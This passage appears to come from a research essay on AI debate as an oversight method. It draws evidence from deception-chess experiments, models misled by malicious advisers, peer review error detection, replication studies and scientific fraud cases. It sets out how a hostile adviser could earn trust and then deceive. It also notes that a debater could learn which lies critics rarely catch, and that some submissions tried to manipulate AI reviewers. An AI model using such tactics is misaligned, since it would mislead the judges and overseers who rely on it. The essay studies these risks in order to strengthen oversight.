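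Whether a player can learn to trust an oracle depends on how much a hostile oracle would gain by pretending to be friendly. In one example, a player opens two of many doors, one at a time, with the oracle's advice. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. A friendly oracle points to the great prize first. A hostile one wouldn't, because having the player's trust on the second turn isn't worth giving up the great prize. Finding the great prize therefore shows that the oracle is friendly.

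Another version of the game adds a trap that works only if the player opens it second, and that does far more harm than the great prize does good. A hostile oracle will point the player to the prize to gain trust and then to the trap, so good advice on the first turn no longer proves anything. Chess is closer to this version, since losing a queen can undo 20 good moves. In the first Deception Chess game, Aphyer planned to wait for a chance to do that kind of damage.

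A friendly oracle can also struggle to get the best move accepted, because the move may look strange and a hostile oracle can say anything a friendly one can. Miller and colleagues expected that a friendly oracle might need to suggest moves that look strong as well as being strong. After the others rejected the winning sacrifice, Zane likewise wondered whether an honest adviser should sometimes avoid moves that look suspicious.

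Miller and colleagues also suggested letting a friendly and a hostile oracle debate each other in front of the player. This would be much closer to AI debate than either the single oracle or Zane's games.

### Newer studies with parts of the test

Nobody seems to have built these oracles or run a larger chess study with lying advisers since 2023. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research, notes that researchers have studied reliance on advice less in artificial players than in people.

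Some newer experiments are similar but don't include a liar. *Explore the Reasoning Capability of LLMs in the Chess Testbed* (2024) had language models choose between two moves with the help of explanations. In *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026), models compared answers to mate-in-one puzzles before a judge, but every model's task was to find the right move.

*MT-PingEval* (2026) gave two cooperating models different information about a chess problem with two possible answers. When one Gemini 2.5 model proposed an answer early, its partner accepted correct proposals far more often than wrong ones. But Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted wrong proposals about as often as chance would predict, and the smaller Flash model accepted them more often.

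Explanations can also mislead a model when nobody intends them to. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, used 200 endgame puzzles and sometimes showed a model a plausible explanation from a different puzzle. The irrelevant explanation lowered the probability the model assigned to the correct move.

The closest recent experiment with deliberate deception used tasks other than chess. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) asked six recent models to find a safe download among dangerous websites, choose the best deal among listings that included a scam, and pick the code change that fixed a security flaw. GPT-5 acted as an adviser that had the right answer and tried either to help or to mislead the models.

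Without advice, each model succeeded on 67–74% of tasks on average. Helpful advice raised success by about 20 percentage points, and malicious advice lowered it by about 41. Models that did well alone weren't reliably better at resisting bad advice. When Robinson and colleagues asked the models to rate the suggested actions, the average rating was positive for helpful advice and negative for malicious advice, but the models often failed to act on this distinction. A procedure that used the models' own ratings to decide when to follow advice recovered much of the lost performance.

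Zane and Robinson and colleagues found a similar gap between judging advice and acting on it. A debate judge might do better by rating each claim separately before naming a winner. But *Under the Influence* tested consultancy rather than debate, and used only 24 tasks.

### What a decisive test would need

A proper debate needs two equally strong debaters, each arguing for a different move and free to answer the other. In Deception Chess the liars outnumbered the honest adviser two to one, and in Willis's second debate nobody could reply. A random draw should decide who defends the better move, and the judge shouldn't be able to track which debater is which across positions. Otherwise the judge can trust whichever debater gave good advice earlier, as a player can during a full game.

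A test also needs positions where one move decides the game. One commenter on Zane's plans pointed out that a single ordinary move is weak evidence of skill. If a 300-point advantage is spread evenly over 30 moves, each move carries only about 1/√30 of it, or 55 points. The stronger player would then have the better move about 58% of the time, compared with winning 85% of whole games.

Zane reached a similar view in *Suggestions for chess puzzles*, which asks for positions with a single best move, mostly ones where that move is best for strategic reasons. If the reason is a short sequence of captures, the judge can just check it. Epoch AI has generated 100 new positions for its benchmark *Chess Puzzles*, each with one best move according to the engine Stockfish, but a debate test would have to select the strategic ones.

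The hardest part of judging chess by argument is keeping the debaters from playing on in words. If one says that a move loses a knight and the other answers with a counterattack, they are already doing so. A commenter warned that with enough time, debaters could play out practically the whole game this way. A test could measure this by varying how many future moves the debaters may mention, from none up to the end of the game.

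For comparison, judges should also choose between the same two moves with no arguments, and after hearing only one adviser. Some positions should have two honest advisers who disagree, since a judge may side with the weaker adviser simply because that adviser thinks more like the judge.

Using different language models could provide large gaps in chess skill. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026), GPT-5 solved 88% of puzzles that involve attacking two pieces at once, while Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 4%. Explaining a move well is harder. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) tested whether the ideas that models use to explain an engine's move still hold in continuations the models haven't seen. Claude Fable 5 scored 3.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 6.2% when only asked for an explanation. A method that first looks for reusable chess ideas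 raised these scores to 29.6% and 20.5%, respectively.

Debaters this poor at explaining might lose even when they are honest. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) offers one way to improve them: training them on explanations built from an engine's search, including why the rejected moves fail. But improving explanations may weaken play, since *Three-Body Alignment* (2026) found that a model's moves got worse when its explanations were made more like a grandmaster's.

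Model judges also need to be used carefully. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) reports that an unaided judge model gave chess commentary near-perfect scores for relevance and completeness, and recommends checking factual claims with an engine. Experimenters can use an engine to grade the experiment afterwards, but letting the judge use one during the debate would reveal the answer.

The test would need far more than two games. Reliably detecting an improvement from 60% correct verdicts to 70% would take about 350 verdicts in each condition. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026), a study of honest help, recruited 20 players through local chess clubs for an hour each. Twenty such players could give 360 verdicts by judging 18 positions each, which would take each player about three hours at ten minutes a position. A careful study should use more players, because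 one person's verdicts tend to resemble each other.

If judges beat the comparison conditions even when debaters can't mention any future moves, arguments about chess can expose a bad move without anyone playing on. If judges improve only as debaters are allowed to mention more future moves, they still rely on seeing how the game would continue, which debaters can't show them when the question is whether a bridge is safe.

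## How many errors peer reviewers find

Scientists often have to judge claims that can't be settled by looking at a final board position, such as whether a drug works or a bridge is safe. Before publishing such a claim, the editors of a journal or conference usually ask a few specialists to criticise it. Researchers have measured how well this peer review works by planting errors in papers and counting how many the reviewers report.

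### From submission to decision

In the American Headache Society's *Publication Ethics* (2016), a journal editor describes how peer review usually works. The editor first asks whether a new manuscript is interesting, has ethical approval and justifies its conclusion. The editor can accept or reject it immediately, or give it to an associate editor, who chooses the reviewers. The reviewers recommend acceptance, minor or major revisions, or rejection. The editor can overrule them but rarely does.

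Large computer science conferences review papers on a timetable. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2021 round of NeurIPS, which received 9,122 papers in May. By early August, nearly every paper still under review had at least three reviews. Authors had a week to respond, and then the reviewers discussed the paper. An area chair, who handled about 13 papers, recommended a decision, and senior committee members helped with borderline cases. Authors learned the result in late September.

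In debate terms, the author defends the answer "these findings are sound", the reviewers are critics, and the editor or area chair is the weak judge. The judge usually knows less about the topic than the author and relies heavily on the reviews. Unlike a debater, though, a reviewer doesn't defend a rival answer. Peer review also needn't be zero-sum, as debate is, because the author and reviewer may both be pleased with a better paper.

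### Critics with little to gain

Peer review has few of the features that might make false claims lose. A reviewer can settle some points by redoing a calculation or working through a proof, but no external check decides the outcome, which is a matter of judgment.

Reviewers can't verify every step either. They rarely see the raw data and may not check everything they do see. The NeurIPS form let reviewers call themselves "fairly confident" while stating that "Math/other details were not carefully checked." The area chair depends on these reviews and is even further from the evidence.

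Winning in peer review means getting accepted, and that also depends on whether editors find a paper new and important as well as correct. They may reject a sound paper because it is dull, or accept an exciting one that has a hidden error.

Peer review differs from debate most in its incentives. Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues point out in *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review* that most reviewers work unpaid and anonymously. At one ecology journal that lets reviewers sign their reports, only 5.6% do. A reviewer who spends a weekend finding a subtle error therefore gains little over one who spends an hour and finds nothing. At five Elsevier journals, reviewers accepted 43.6% of invitations in 2010 but only 30.9% in 2017.

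Reviewers usually have enough space to explain a flaw once they find it. Finding it is harder, because they may have only a few hours to review work that took the author months. Many also get just one round of criticism, so they can't always follow up on an evasive reply.

A low detection rate in peer review would be weak evidence against debate, because Bob, unlike a reviewer, loses if he misses Alice's lie. But it would also undermine the argument that lies should lose in debate because scientists already catch each other's errors.

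### Papers with planted errors

In 1998 William Baxt and colleagues sent an invented paper to reviewers for the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. It described a trial in which a drug relieved migraines, and it contained 10 major and 13 minor errors. Of the 203 reviewers who replied, 68% didn't realise that the results failed to support the conclusion. The 15 who recommended acceptance had found 17% of the major errors on average, while those who recommended rejection had found 39%.

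The same year, Fiona Godlee and colleagues published a similar experiment with a paper that the medical journal *BMJ* had already accepted. They put eight weaknesses into it and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 replied. Some reviewers knew who the authors were, and some had to sign their reports, but neither condition clearly changed how many weaknesses they found. Porsdam Mann and colleagues note that only 10% of the reviewers found four or more, and 16% found none.

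*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) tested whether training helps. The researchers added nine major and five minor errors to each of three published papers about ways of organising medical care. The 609 *BMJ* reviewers who agreed to take part started with the first paper. One group then attended a full-day workshop, another received a self-teaching package, and a third had no training. The second paper followed two to three months later, and the third about six months after the training.

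| Study and group | Major errors planted | Average found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues, 1998 | 10 | 3.4 | 34% |
| Godlee and colleagues, 1998 | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper, all groups | 9 | 2.58 | 29% |
| Second paper, no training | 9 | 2.13 | 24% |
| Second paper, after workshop | 9 | 2.96 | 33% |
| Second paper, after self-teaching | 9 | 3.14 | 35% |
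| Third paper, no training | 9 | 2.71 | 30% |
| Third paper, after workshop | 9 | 3.18 | 35% |
| Third paper, after self-teaching | 9 | 3.37 | 37% |

Training helped reviewers find up to one more error in the second paper. By the third paper, the difference was no longer statistically significant after allowing for how the reviewers did at the start. Even the best group missed well over half of the major errors. A review by Cochrane, which summarises medical evidence, likewise found that training may make reviewers slightly better at detecting errors.

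These percentages may make reviewers look worse than they are. Schroter and colleagues note that some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough errors to reject the paper. One serious flaw is enough to reject a paper, just as exposing one lie can be enough to win a debate. In the group without training, 76% recommended rejecting the second paper, although they had found only about two of its nine major errors. The reviewers also knew they were in a study, which may have made them more careful or less careful.

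Papers with nine major errors are unusually easy to reject. If a reviewer has a 29% chance of noticing each error independently, they have a 95% chance of noticing at least one of the nine. If a paper has only one such error, the reviewer will miss it 71% of the time. A clever liar in a debate would presumably rely on one well-hidden falsehood rather than nine.

### Three reviewers and one error

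Most papers have more than one reviewer. If three reviewers each have a 29% chance of catching an error, and one reviewer's success tells us nothing about another's, the chance that at least one catches it is

1 − (1 − 0.29)³ ≈ 0.64

Three reviewers would therefore miss about a third of such errors instead of 71%.

This is optimistic because some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose 60% of reviewers notice each of three easy errors, but 13% notice each of six hard ones. The average reviewer still finds 2.58 of the nine. At least one of three reviewers catches each easy error 94% of the time and each hard one 34%, so together they find an average of 54% of the errors.

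Real errors do differ in how often reviewers find them. In a later analysis, *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) reported that reviewers noticed biased assignment of patients to treatments more often than any other flaw. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected the papers found it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about a study's context.

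Reviewers vary in skill too. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a commentary on peer review, the number of errors reviewers found in the first paper had a standard deviation of 1.9. If all reviewers had been equally good, it would have been at most about 1.4. This variation wouldn't reduce the 64% if editors chose reviewers at random, but three reviewers from the same small field may all be hasty or accept the same faulty method. Adding reviewers who think alike has the same weakness as training KataGo against copies of itself.

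Even when a reviewer catches an error, the editor has to believe the reviewer. With three independent reviewers, about two-thirds of the errors caught are caught by only one of them. The editor then has one report describing a serious flaw and two that don't mention it. If the editor can't check the claim, deciding whether to trust that reviewer is much like judging a debate.

### When two committees review the same papers

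Researchers who plant errors in a paper know what reviewers should find, but most decisions about real papers have no known right answer. NeurIPS twice tested its decisions by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the 2014 experiment and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers. Both accepted 22, only about half of the papers each committee accepted.

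The 2021 experiment, the source of Leike's 77% agreement figure, had similar results. The committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, and each would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) uses public review scores to estimate how often two committees would disagree at ICLR, another machine-learning conference. The estimates for 2017–2025 range from 20% to 25%, with no clear trend as submissions grew about 24-fold. But these estimates seem too low, partly because reviewers see each other's opinions before they settle on their final scores.

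Much of the disagreement between reviewers is not about errors. Cortes and Lawrence split each score into the reviewers' shared view of the paper, the reviewer's usual generosity, and the reviewer's individual opinion of that paper. After correcting for generosity, about half of the variation in scores was individual opinion. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked committee members in 2021 about papers on which two committees had reached different decisions. In 48% of the answers, the respondent described the paper as borderline and said it could have gone either way. In 45% the respondent stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right.

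In some splits, one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or closely related earlier work that the other had missed. The organisers accepted a paper if either committee recommended it, unless the other had found a "fatal flaw", such as a mistake in a major result that the authors couldn't easily fix. For this reason, they rejected four papers that one committee wanted to accept. In two more cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal.

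The disagreement rate can't show how many errors both committees missed. Suppose each committee independently catches 80% of serious errors. Then exactly one will catch the error in 32% of flawed papers, and both will miss it in 4%. If each catches only 20%, exactly one will still catch the error in 32% of flawed papers, but both will miss it in 64%.

Cortes and Lawrence compared the 2014 reviewers' scores with how often later papers cited each submission. They found no significant correlation among accepted papers. Among rejected papers that eventually appeared elsewhere, those with lower scores tended to have fewer citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones. However, citations measure influence, and researchers may cite a paper without noticing an error in it.

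### AI systems as reviewers

In planted-error studies, some AI reviewers now find most of the errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and tested language models and two commercial reviewing tools on them. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 errors and the worst found 30. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 24–37% for human reviewers, because the errors and papers were different and no people reviewed them. Litvak's first set of errors was so easy that the models found nearly all of them. Making harder errors often meant deleting something from the paper, such as the explanation of how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

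Together, the systems found 93 of the 100 errors. The seven that every system missed were omissions. If the eleven systems Litvak ranked had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing a given error would have been about one in 6,500. Seven shared misses are therefore strong evidence that some errors are hard for all of them. Running the same model three times didn't uncover more errors, but combining different models did. This suggests that a critic that is a copy of the author may be less useful than an equally capable critic with different training.

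The other drawback of a thorough AI reviewer is the length of its report. GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments per paper, and Litvak didn't measure how many were wrong. An editor would have to find the seven or so planted errors among those comments, along with any flaws already in the paper.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) did measure false alarms. The researchers planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and also gave the AI reviewers clean copies. The best of twelve systems found 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the criticisms of clean papers were clearly false. Criticisms of the mathematics were much less reliable. Across the more capable systems, 30% of the mathematical criticisms were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning,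 so a judge who accepted every one would often side with a mistaken critic.

Skepthical, a system that had to retrieve and read the cited papers, found 47% of the citation errors planted in astrophysics papers. Claude Code, a general-purpose AI agent that could download the cited papers but never did, found 27%. Skepthical had no such advantage in machine learning, perhaps because the models' training had already covered that literature.

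Planted errors may not resemble the mistakes that scientists actually make. *SPOT*, a benchmark introduced in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), uses real papers with errors that the authors acknowledged or a retraction notice confirmed. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 29 of the benchmark's mathematical errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them with a single request. Google's Paper Assistant Tool, or PAT, which uses the same model to examine each part of a paper in depth, found 26. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* had reported a best result of 21.1%, but it graded answers more strictly. The benchmark includes only errors that somebody eventually found, so success on it doesn't show how well AI reviewers would find errors that everyone has missed.

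### Fabricated papers

A debate judge has to deal with deliberate lies as well as honest mistakes. *BadScientist* (2025) tested AI reviewers on fabricated papers, and the reviewers accepted many of them. Attempts to detect the fabrications did little better than chance, and telling reviewers to check for integrity sometimes increased acceptance. Some reviewers raised concerns about a paper's integrity and then recommended accepting it. Robinson and colleagues saw the same gap between noticing that advice is bad and acting on that knowledge.

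AI reviewers can also favour a certain kind of writing. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), they scored AI-written papers higher than human-written ones. Human annotators compared the 15 matched pairs with the largest score gaps, and preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of judgments and the AI-written paper in 33.3%. If a debate judge has a similar preference, a debater can gain by writing in that style, whichever answer it defends.

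Authors have an incentive to exploit these weaknesses. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) describes an experimental conference for AI-written research. The organisers found and rejected two submissions that tried to manipulate the AI reviewers. The three reviewing models' scores had an average correlation of 0.48, so the models often disagreed about which papers were good.

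### More papers for each reviewer

Conferences may have little choice about using AI reviewers. Jayaram and colleagues count 17,051 submissions to three leading machine-learning conferences in 2020 and 45,354 in 2025, and they estimate nearly 74,000 for 2026. These totals count a paper once for each conference it was submitted to, but each submission needs reviews.

Some reviewers already have AI write their reviews. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) reports that a detection company flagged 21% of 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-generated, although the conference's policies forbade such reviews. If every paper had four reviews and the AI-generated ones fell at random, about a fifth of papers would have received at least two. When those two come from the same model, an editor may think that two people independently found no errors, although the second review adds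 almost nothing.

### Errors that never reach a reviewer

Counting the errors reviewers find leaves out much of what peer review is for. Reviewers also ask authors to explain unclear methods or run missing analyses, which can improve a paper that had no serious error. Authors who expect criticism may also check their work more carefully before submitting it. Planted-error studies can't measure this effect, because the researchers add the errors after the authors have finished.

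Even unreliable reviewers can deter mistakes. Suppose a final check takes an author two weeks, and without it one paper in five would contain a serious error. If reviewers catch the error, the rejection delays the author by six months. The check is worth the author's time if reviewers catch more than about 38% of such errors. In the earlier example, one reviewer with a 29% chance of catching the error wouldn't be enough, but three with a combined chance of 54% would.

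Debate training is also mainly meant to deter lies, since users may later rely on a debater's first answer alone. Bob doesn't have to catch every lie for Alice to learn to be honest. But deterrence is weakest for the errors that critics rarely catch. An author who knows that reviewers overlook omissions can leave something out with little risk, and a debater could similarly learn which lies are rarely caught.

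The best recent evidence about checking papers before submission comes from PAT, an AI tool that Jayaram and colleagues offered for voluntary use to authors preparing papers for STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, and ICML, a machine learning conference. It examined more than 4,700 submissions. Of the authors who answered a survey, 11.6% at STOC and 35.4% at ICML said it had found a problem in their theory that took more than an hour to fix. At ICML, 31% ran new experiments because of its comments. One author described "an embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months".

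These results come from 124 respondents at STOC and 733 at ICML, and authors who found the tool useful may have been more likely to reply. Only 56% of the STOC respondents and 65% of those at ICML said PAT's feedback was mostly or entirely factual. But the authors knew their own work well enough to recognise many false criticisms, and they had no reason to hide a real flaw from themselves. When an author disputes a reviewer's objection, the editor doesn't know the work that well, and the author has a reason to hide a real flaw from the editor.

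## What exposes errors in science over time

After a flawed paper gets past its reviewers, other scientists may still repeat the experiment, build on it or contradict it. The stronger form of the comparison between AI debate and science relies on this longer process. Individual reviewers miss most errors, but science as a whole might still correct itself, and AI debate might work the same way. That depends on who finds the errors, what they use to find them and how long it takes.

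### Three accounts of scientific criticism

No number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, but a single black one disproves it. Karl Popper concluded from this in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that scientists should propose theories that some possible observation would contradict, and then look for that observation.

This resembles the refutation asymmetry, but Popper was describing what follows from an observation once somebody has made it. Finding the black swan can still be hard, as it was for Bob when Alice claimed that none existed.

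Popper recognised that a refutation can be mistaken, and wanted scientists to give up a theory only after finding a repeatable effect that contradicted it. In 2011 physicists on the OPERA experiment in Italy timed neutrinos arriving from CERN about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. Most physicists suspected an error, but they couldn't locate it until the team traced it some months later, mainly to a badly connected fibre-optic cable. Similarly, in an AI debate, Bob may suspect that an obfuscated argument contains an error but be unable to locate it.

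In a 1942 essay now known as *The Normative Structure of Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton described "organized skepticism", the norm that scientists suspend judgement until the evidence is in and examine every claim by the same standards. He thought fraud was nearly absent from science, and credited this to "rigorous policing" by other experts rather than to the good character of scientists.

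Merton added that doctors and lawyers serve clients who can't judge their work, whereas scientists mostly answer to each other. He argued that scientists have more reason to evade the norms when a lay audience becomes more important. AI debate keeps the expert critic, but by design that critic has to persuade a lay judge, who can be exploited in the way Merton described.

In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), the philosopher Helen Longino argued that evidence supports a hypothesis only when combined with background assumptions, and that critics can miss errors in these assumptions because nobody criticises an assumption everyone shares. Anthropologists who believed that men's hunting had driven human evolution took ancient stone tools as evidence of hunting. Others pointed out that women could have used the same tools to gather and prepare plants. The tools fitted both accounts, so the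 disagreement had to come from people who started with different assumptions.

Longino's conditions for useful criticism include public venues, shared standards, a community that changes its mind in response, and roughly equal intellectual authority among the critics. A debate gives both sides equal standing and an obvious place to object. But two copies of one system share nearly all their assumptions, and Longino thought errors were most likely to stay hidden when critics share assumptions.

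### How many findings survive a repetition

If scientists regularly repeated each other's work, most published findings should hold up, because repetition would have exposed the others. In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies that three psychology journals had published in 2008. The original studies had reported a statistically significant effect, one that chance alone would rarely produce, in 97% of cases. Only 36% of the repetitions found one, and their effects were on average about half the size of the originals.

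Colin Camerer and colleagues had more success repeating 18 economics experiments in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (2016). In 2018, they also helped repeat 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*.

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports the broadest test so far, run by SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. SCORE's researchers drew papers from 54 journals in fields from business to sociology. They used the original materials where they could, and other researchers reviewed their plans in advance.

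| Findings repeated | Published | Number | Significant again, in the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 2008 | 100 studies | 36% |
| Laboratory economics | 2011–2014 | 18 studies | 61% |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* | 2010–2015 | 21 studies | 62% |
| Social and behavioural sciences (SCORE) | 2009–2018 | 164 papers | 49% |

In the SCORE project, replications of another 10% of the papers produced a significant result in a different direction from the original. Tim Parker, a biologist outside the project, told The New York Times (2026) that the low rate was consistent with earlier, smaller studies.

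A failed repetition doesn't show that the original finding was false, still less that anyone lied. In the SCORE project, the median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original papers to 0.10 in the repetitions. Suppose a study reported a correlation of 0.25 and researchers repeat it with 330 people. If the true correlation is 0.25, they have a 99.6% chance of detecting it, which was also the median chance in the project. If the true correlation is 0.10, the chance is only 44%, so the repetition would fail more often than not, even though the original study had exaggerated a real effect.

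The share of papers that pass also depends on how success is defined. The SCORE researchers applied 13 measures, and the share ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest figure comes from pooling the original and new data, which favours the original result because every paper in the sample had reported a positive one.

Even with these allowances, the results count against the idea that ordinary scientific criticism removes most errors. The papers had been in well-known journals for years, and many exaggerated effects had still not been corrected. Other scientists may have suspected them. In the 2018 project, researchers traded bets on which findings would replicate, and the prices predicted the results well. Many people could apparently recognise a doubtful finding, but few had much to gain by testing it. In a debate, Bob does have an incentive to test doubtful claims, though he would still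 need some way to turn a suspicion into evidence the judge could use.

Scientists also rarely repeat studies. The SCORE researchers started with 3,900 papers, judged 1,500 of them eligible and completed repetitions for 164. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), the whole programme involved 865 researchers.

A published failure doesn't always change what other scientists write, either. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2021), Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy found that after a finding failed to replicate, only 12% of its citations mentioned the failure. Paul von Hippel estimated in 2022 that a failed replication in the 2015 psychology project reduced citations of the original study by only 5–9%. So an opponent can win the argument about a finding, and most of the audience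 may never hear about it. A debate avoids this problem because the judge reads both sides before deciding.

### How long flawed papers stand

When a journal retracts a paper, it formally withdraws it and tells readers not to rely on it. Steen, Casadevall and Fang (2013), in *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?*, studied 2,047 retracted biomedical papers. Journals retracted them an average of 33 months after publication, with averages of 50 months for papers published by 2002 and 24 months for later ones. Some of that improvement is an artefact, since a 2010 paper retracted by 2012 can't have stood for more than about two years.

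These averages leave out flawed papers that nobody has retracted. They also reflect dishonesty more than mistakes. In an earlier analysis of the same papers, the three researchers attributed about two-thirds of the retractions to misconduct and 21% to error.

A journal can retract a paper long after experts have stopped believing its claim. In 1998 *The Lancet* published a paper by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues that suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. Large studies soon found no such link, but the journal retracted the paper only in 2010, after the journalist Brian Deer had investigated how the team did the research and Britain's medical regulator had ruled against Wakefield. Until then, a reader who trusted the journal's record would have been misled about a question that specialists had largely settled.

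### Two frauds and what exposed them

Diederik Stapel was a well-known social psychologist and a dean at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. He would plan an experiment with a colleague, say he had arranged to run it at schools where he had contacts, and return with a file of results. In many cases he had run no experiment and had made up the numbers.

In 2011 three young researchers in Stapel's department who suspected his data took their evidence to its head. Stapel first denied the accusation, then confessed. Three university committees examined his work and, in their joint report *Flawed Science* (2012), found fraud in 55 publications. People had raised doubts before, without result. The committees found it hard to understand how co-authors and journal reviewers had overlooked statistically impossible results and experiments that could hardly have taken place as described.

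Insiders exposed Stapel by looking at data that most readers never saw. Neither a published replication nor a critic arguing from the text of his papers exposed him.

The case of Michael LaCour, a graduate student at the University of California, Los Angeles, moved much faster. In December 2014 he and Donald Green, a senior political scientist at Columbia University, reported in *Science* that a short conversation with a gay canvasser could change a voter's view of same-sex marriage for months. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla admired the study and began a similar one. Far fewer people answered their survey than LaCour said had answered his.

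They then contacted the company that had supposedly run LaCour's survey. Its staff didn't recognise the project and said it couldn't have carried it out. Broockman and Kalla, working with Peter Aronow, also compared LaCour's starting data with an older national survey and found the two matched suspiciously well. The later answers in LaCour's data looked like his starting data with random noise added. They published their findings in May 2015, Green asked for a retraction, and *Science* withdrew the paper that month. LaCour admitted misrepresenting his funding and the payments to participants, but stood by the results.

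An attempt to repeat the study raised suspicion. The survey company's reply then gave the critics a fact that didn't depend on trusting either side, and the data file supplied the remaining evidence. A capable AI debater with both files could have run the statistical comparison in minutes. It could not have done this with the published article alone, and it would have needed somebody outside the debate to ask the survey company.

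Broockman had worried about the data well before he went public, and friends had warned him that accusing a colleague could harm his career. Stapel's accusers were also junior to him. Debate has a clear advantage over science here, since its rules reward Bob for accusations that turn out to be right.

Exposing fabricated evidence for a claim doesn't show that the claim is false. Broockman and Kalla later ran their own experiment in Miami, and reported in *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016) that a conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. A claim much like LaCour's therefore had real support, even though his evidence was worthless. A judge who sees Bob expose Alice's fabricated evidence should rule against her, but be careful about concluding that her answer is false.

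### Opponents who agree on a test

Daniel Kahneman gave the name "adversarial collaboration" to research that opponents plan together. The two sides write down their predictions in advance and agree on an experiment that could prove either of them wrong. This removes the losing side's common excuse that the experiment was never a fair test.

In a recent example, the Cogitate Consortium tested two theories of consciousness against each other. According to global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when a network that includes the front of the brain broadcasts information about it across the brain. Integrated information theory places consciousness mainly in a densely connected region at the back. Supporters of both theories helped choose the predictions, and other laboratories collected the data. The results appeared in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal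 workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025).

The researchers showed 256 people images of faces, objects and letters for between half a second and one and a half seconds, and measured their brain activity in three ways. Workspace theorists had predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when an image appeared and another when it disappeared. Integrated information theorists had predicted that areas at the back would stay active and synchronized for as long as the image lasted.

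Activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the image, but the researchers didn't find the lasting synchrony. The burst when the image vanished was mostly missing. Each theory had therefore failed at least one test that its own supporters had accepted, and both groups kept their theory and interpreted the results differently.

The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack complains in Replication Index's *Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* that adversarial collaborations are rare and often end with agreement only that "more research is needed". That fits the consciousness study fairly well, but a collaboration on income and happiness settled more. Kahneman had reported in 2010 that day-to-day happiness stops rising above a certain income, and Matthew Killingsworth later found that it keeps rising. With Barbara Mellers as a neutral third party, they reanalysed Killingsworth's data together and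 agreed in 2023 that the levelling off applied only to an unhappy minority. They disagreed about a pattern in data that both could inspect, which is a much narrower question than what consciousness is.

Schimmack's remedy is to let an AI system name the winner, because it has no stake in the outcome. He gave ChatGPT a dispute about one of his statistical methods, and it scored the dispute 5–4 in his favor. But ChatGPT addressed him as "you" and advised him on how to handle his opponent, so it evidently had information about which side was asking. The test of impartiality would have been more convincing if somebody else had submitted the exchange without saying who wanted the verdict.

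Debate could borrow the more useful part of the method by requiring Alice and Bob each to predict the result of a test that the judge can run before they argue further. The judge would give little weight to an answer that makes no specific prediction. This works well when the test is a calculation or a search through a document. The consciousness experiment took several years, and its results were still open to dispute.

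### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematical research comes closest to a finished game of Go when a program can check the proof. A person or an AI system writes the definitions, the statement of the theorem and the proof in Lean, a programming language for this purpose. A small core program, the kernel, then checks whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step does not.

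In November 2026, AI systems proved VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* recounts that Anthropic released a Lean-checked proof just before Thanksgiving and OpenAI released another a few hours later.

The theorem is about two similar calculations on a square table of numbers. Both involve choosing one number from each row, with no two from the same column, and multiplying the chosen numbers together. This is repeated for every possible choice. The permanent adds all the products, while the determinant subtracts some of them. For a table with rows 1, 2 and 3, 4, the determinant is 1×4 − 2×3 = −2 and the permanent is 1×4 + 2×3 = 10. A 20-by-20 table has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. A shortcut finds its determinant in about 160,000 steps, according to Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026), but mathematicians had long suspected that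 the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

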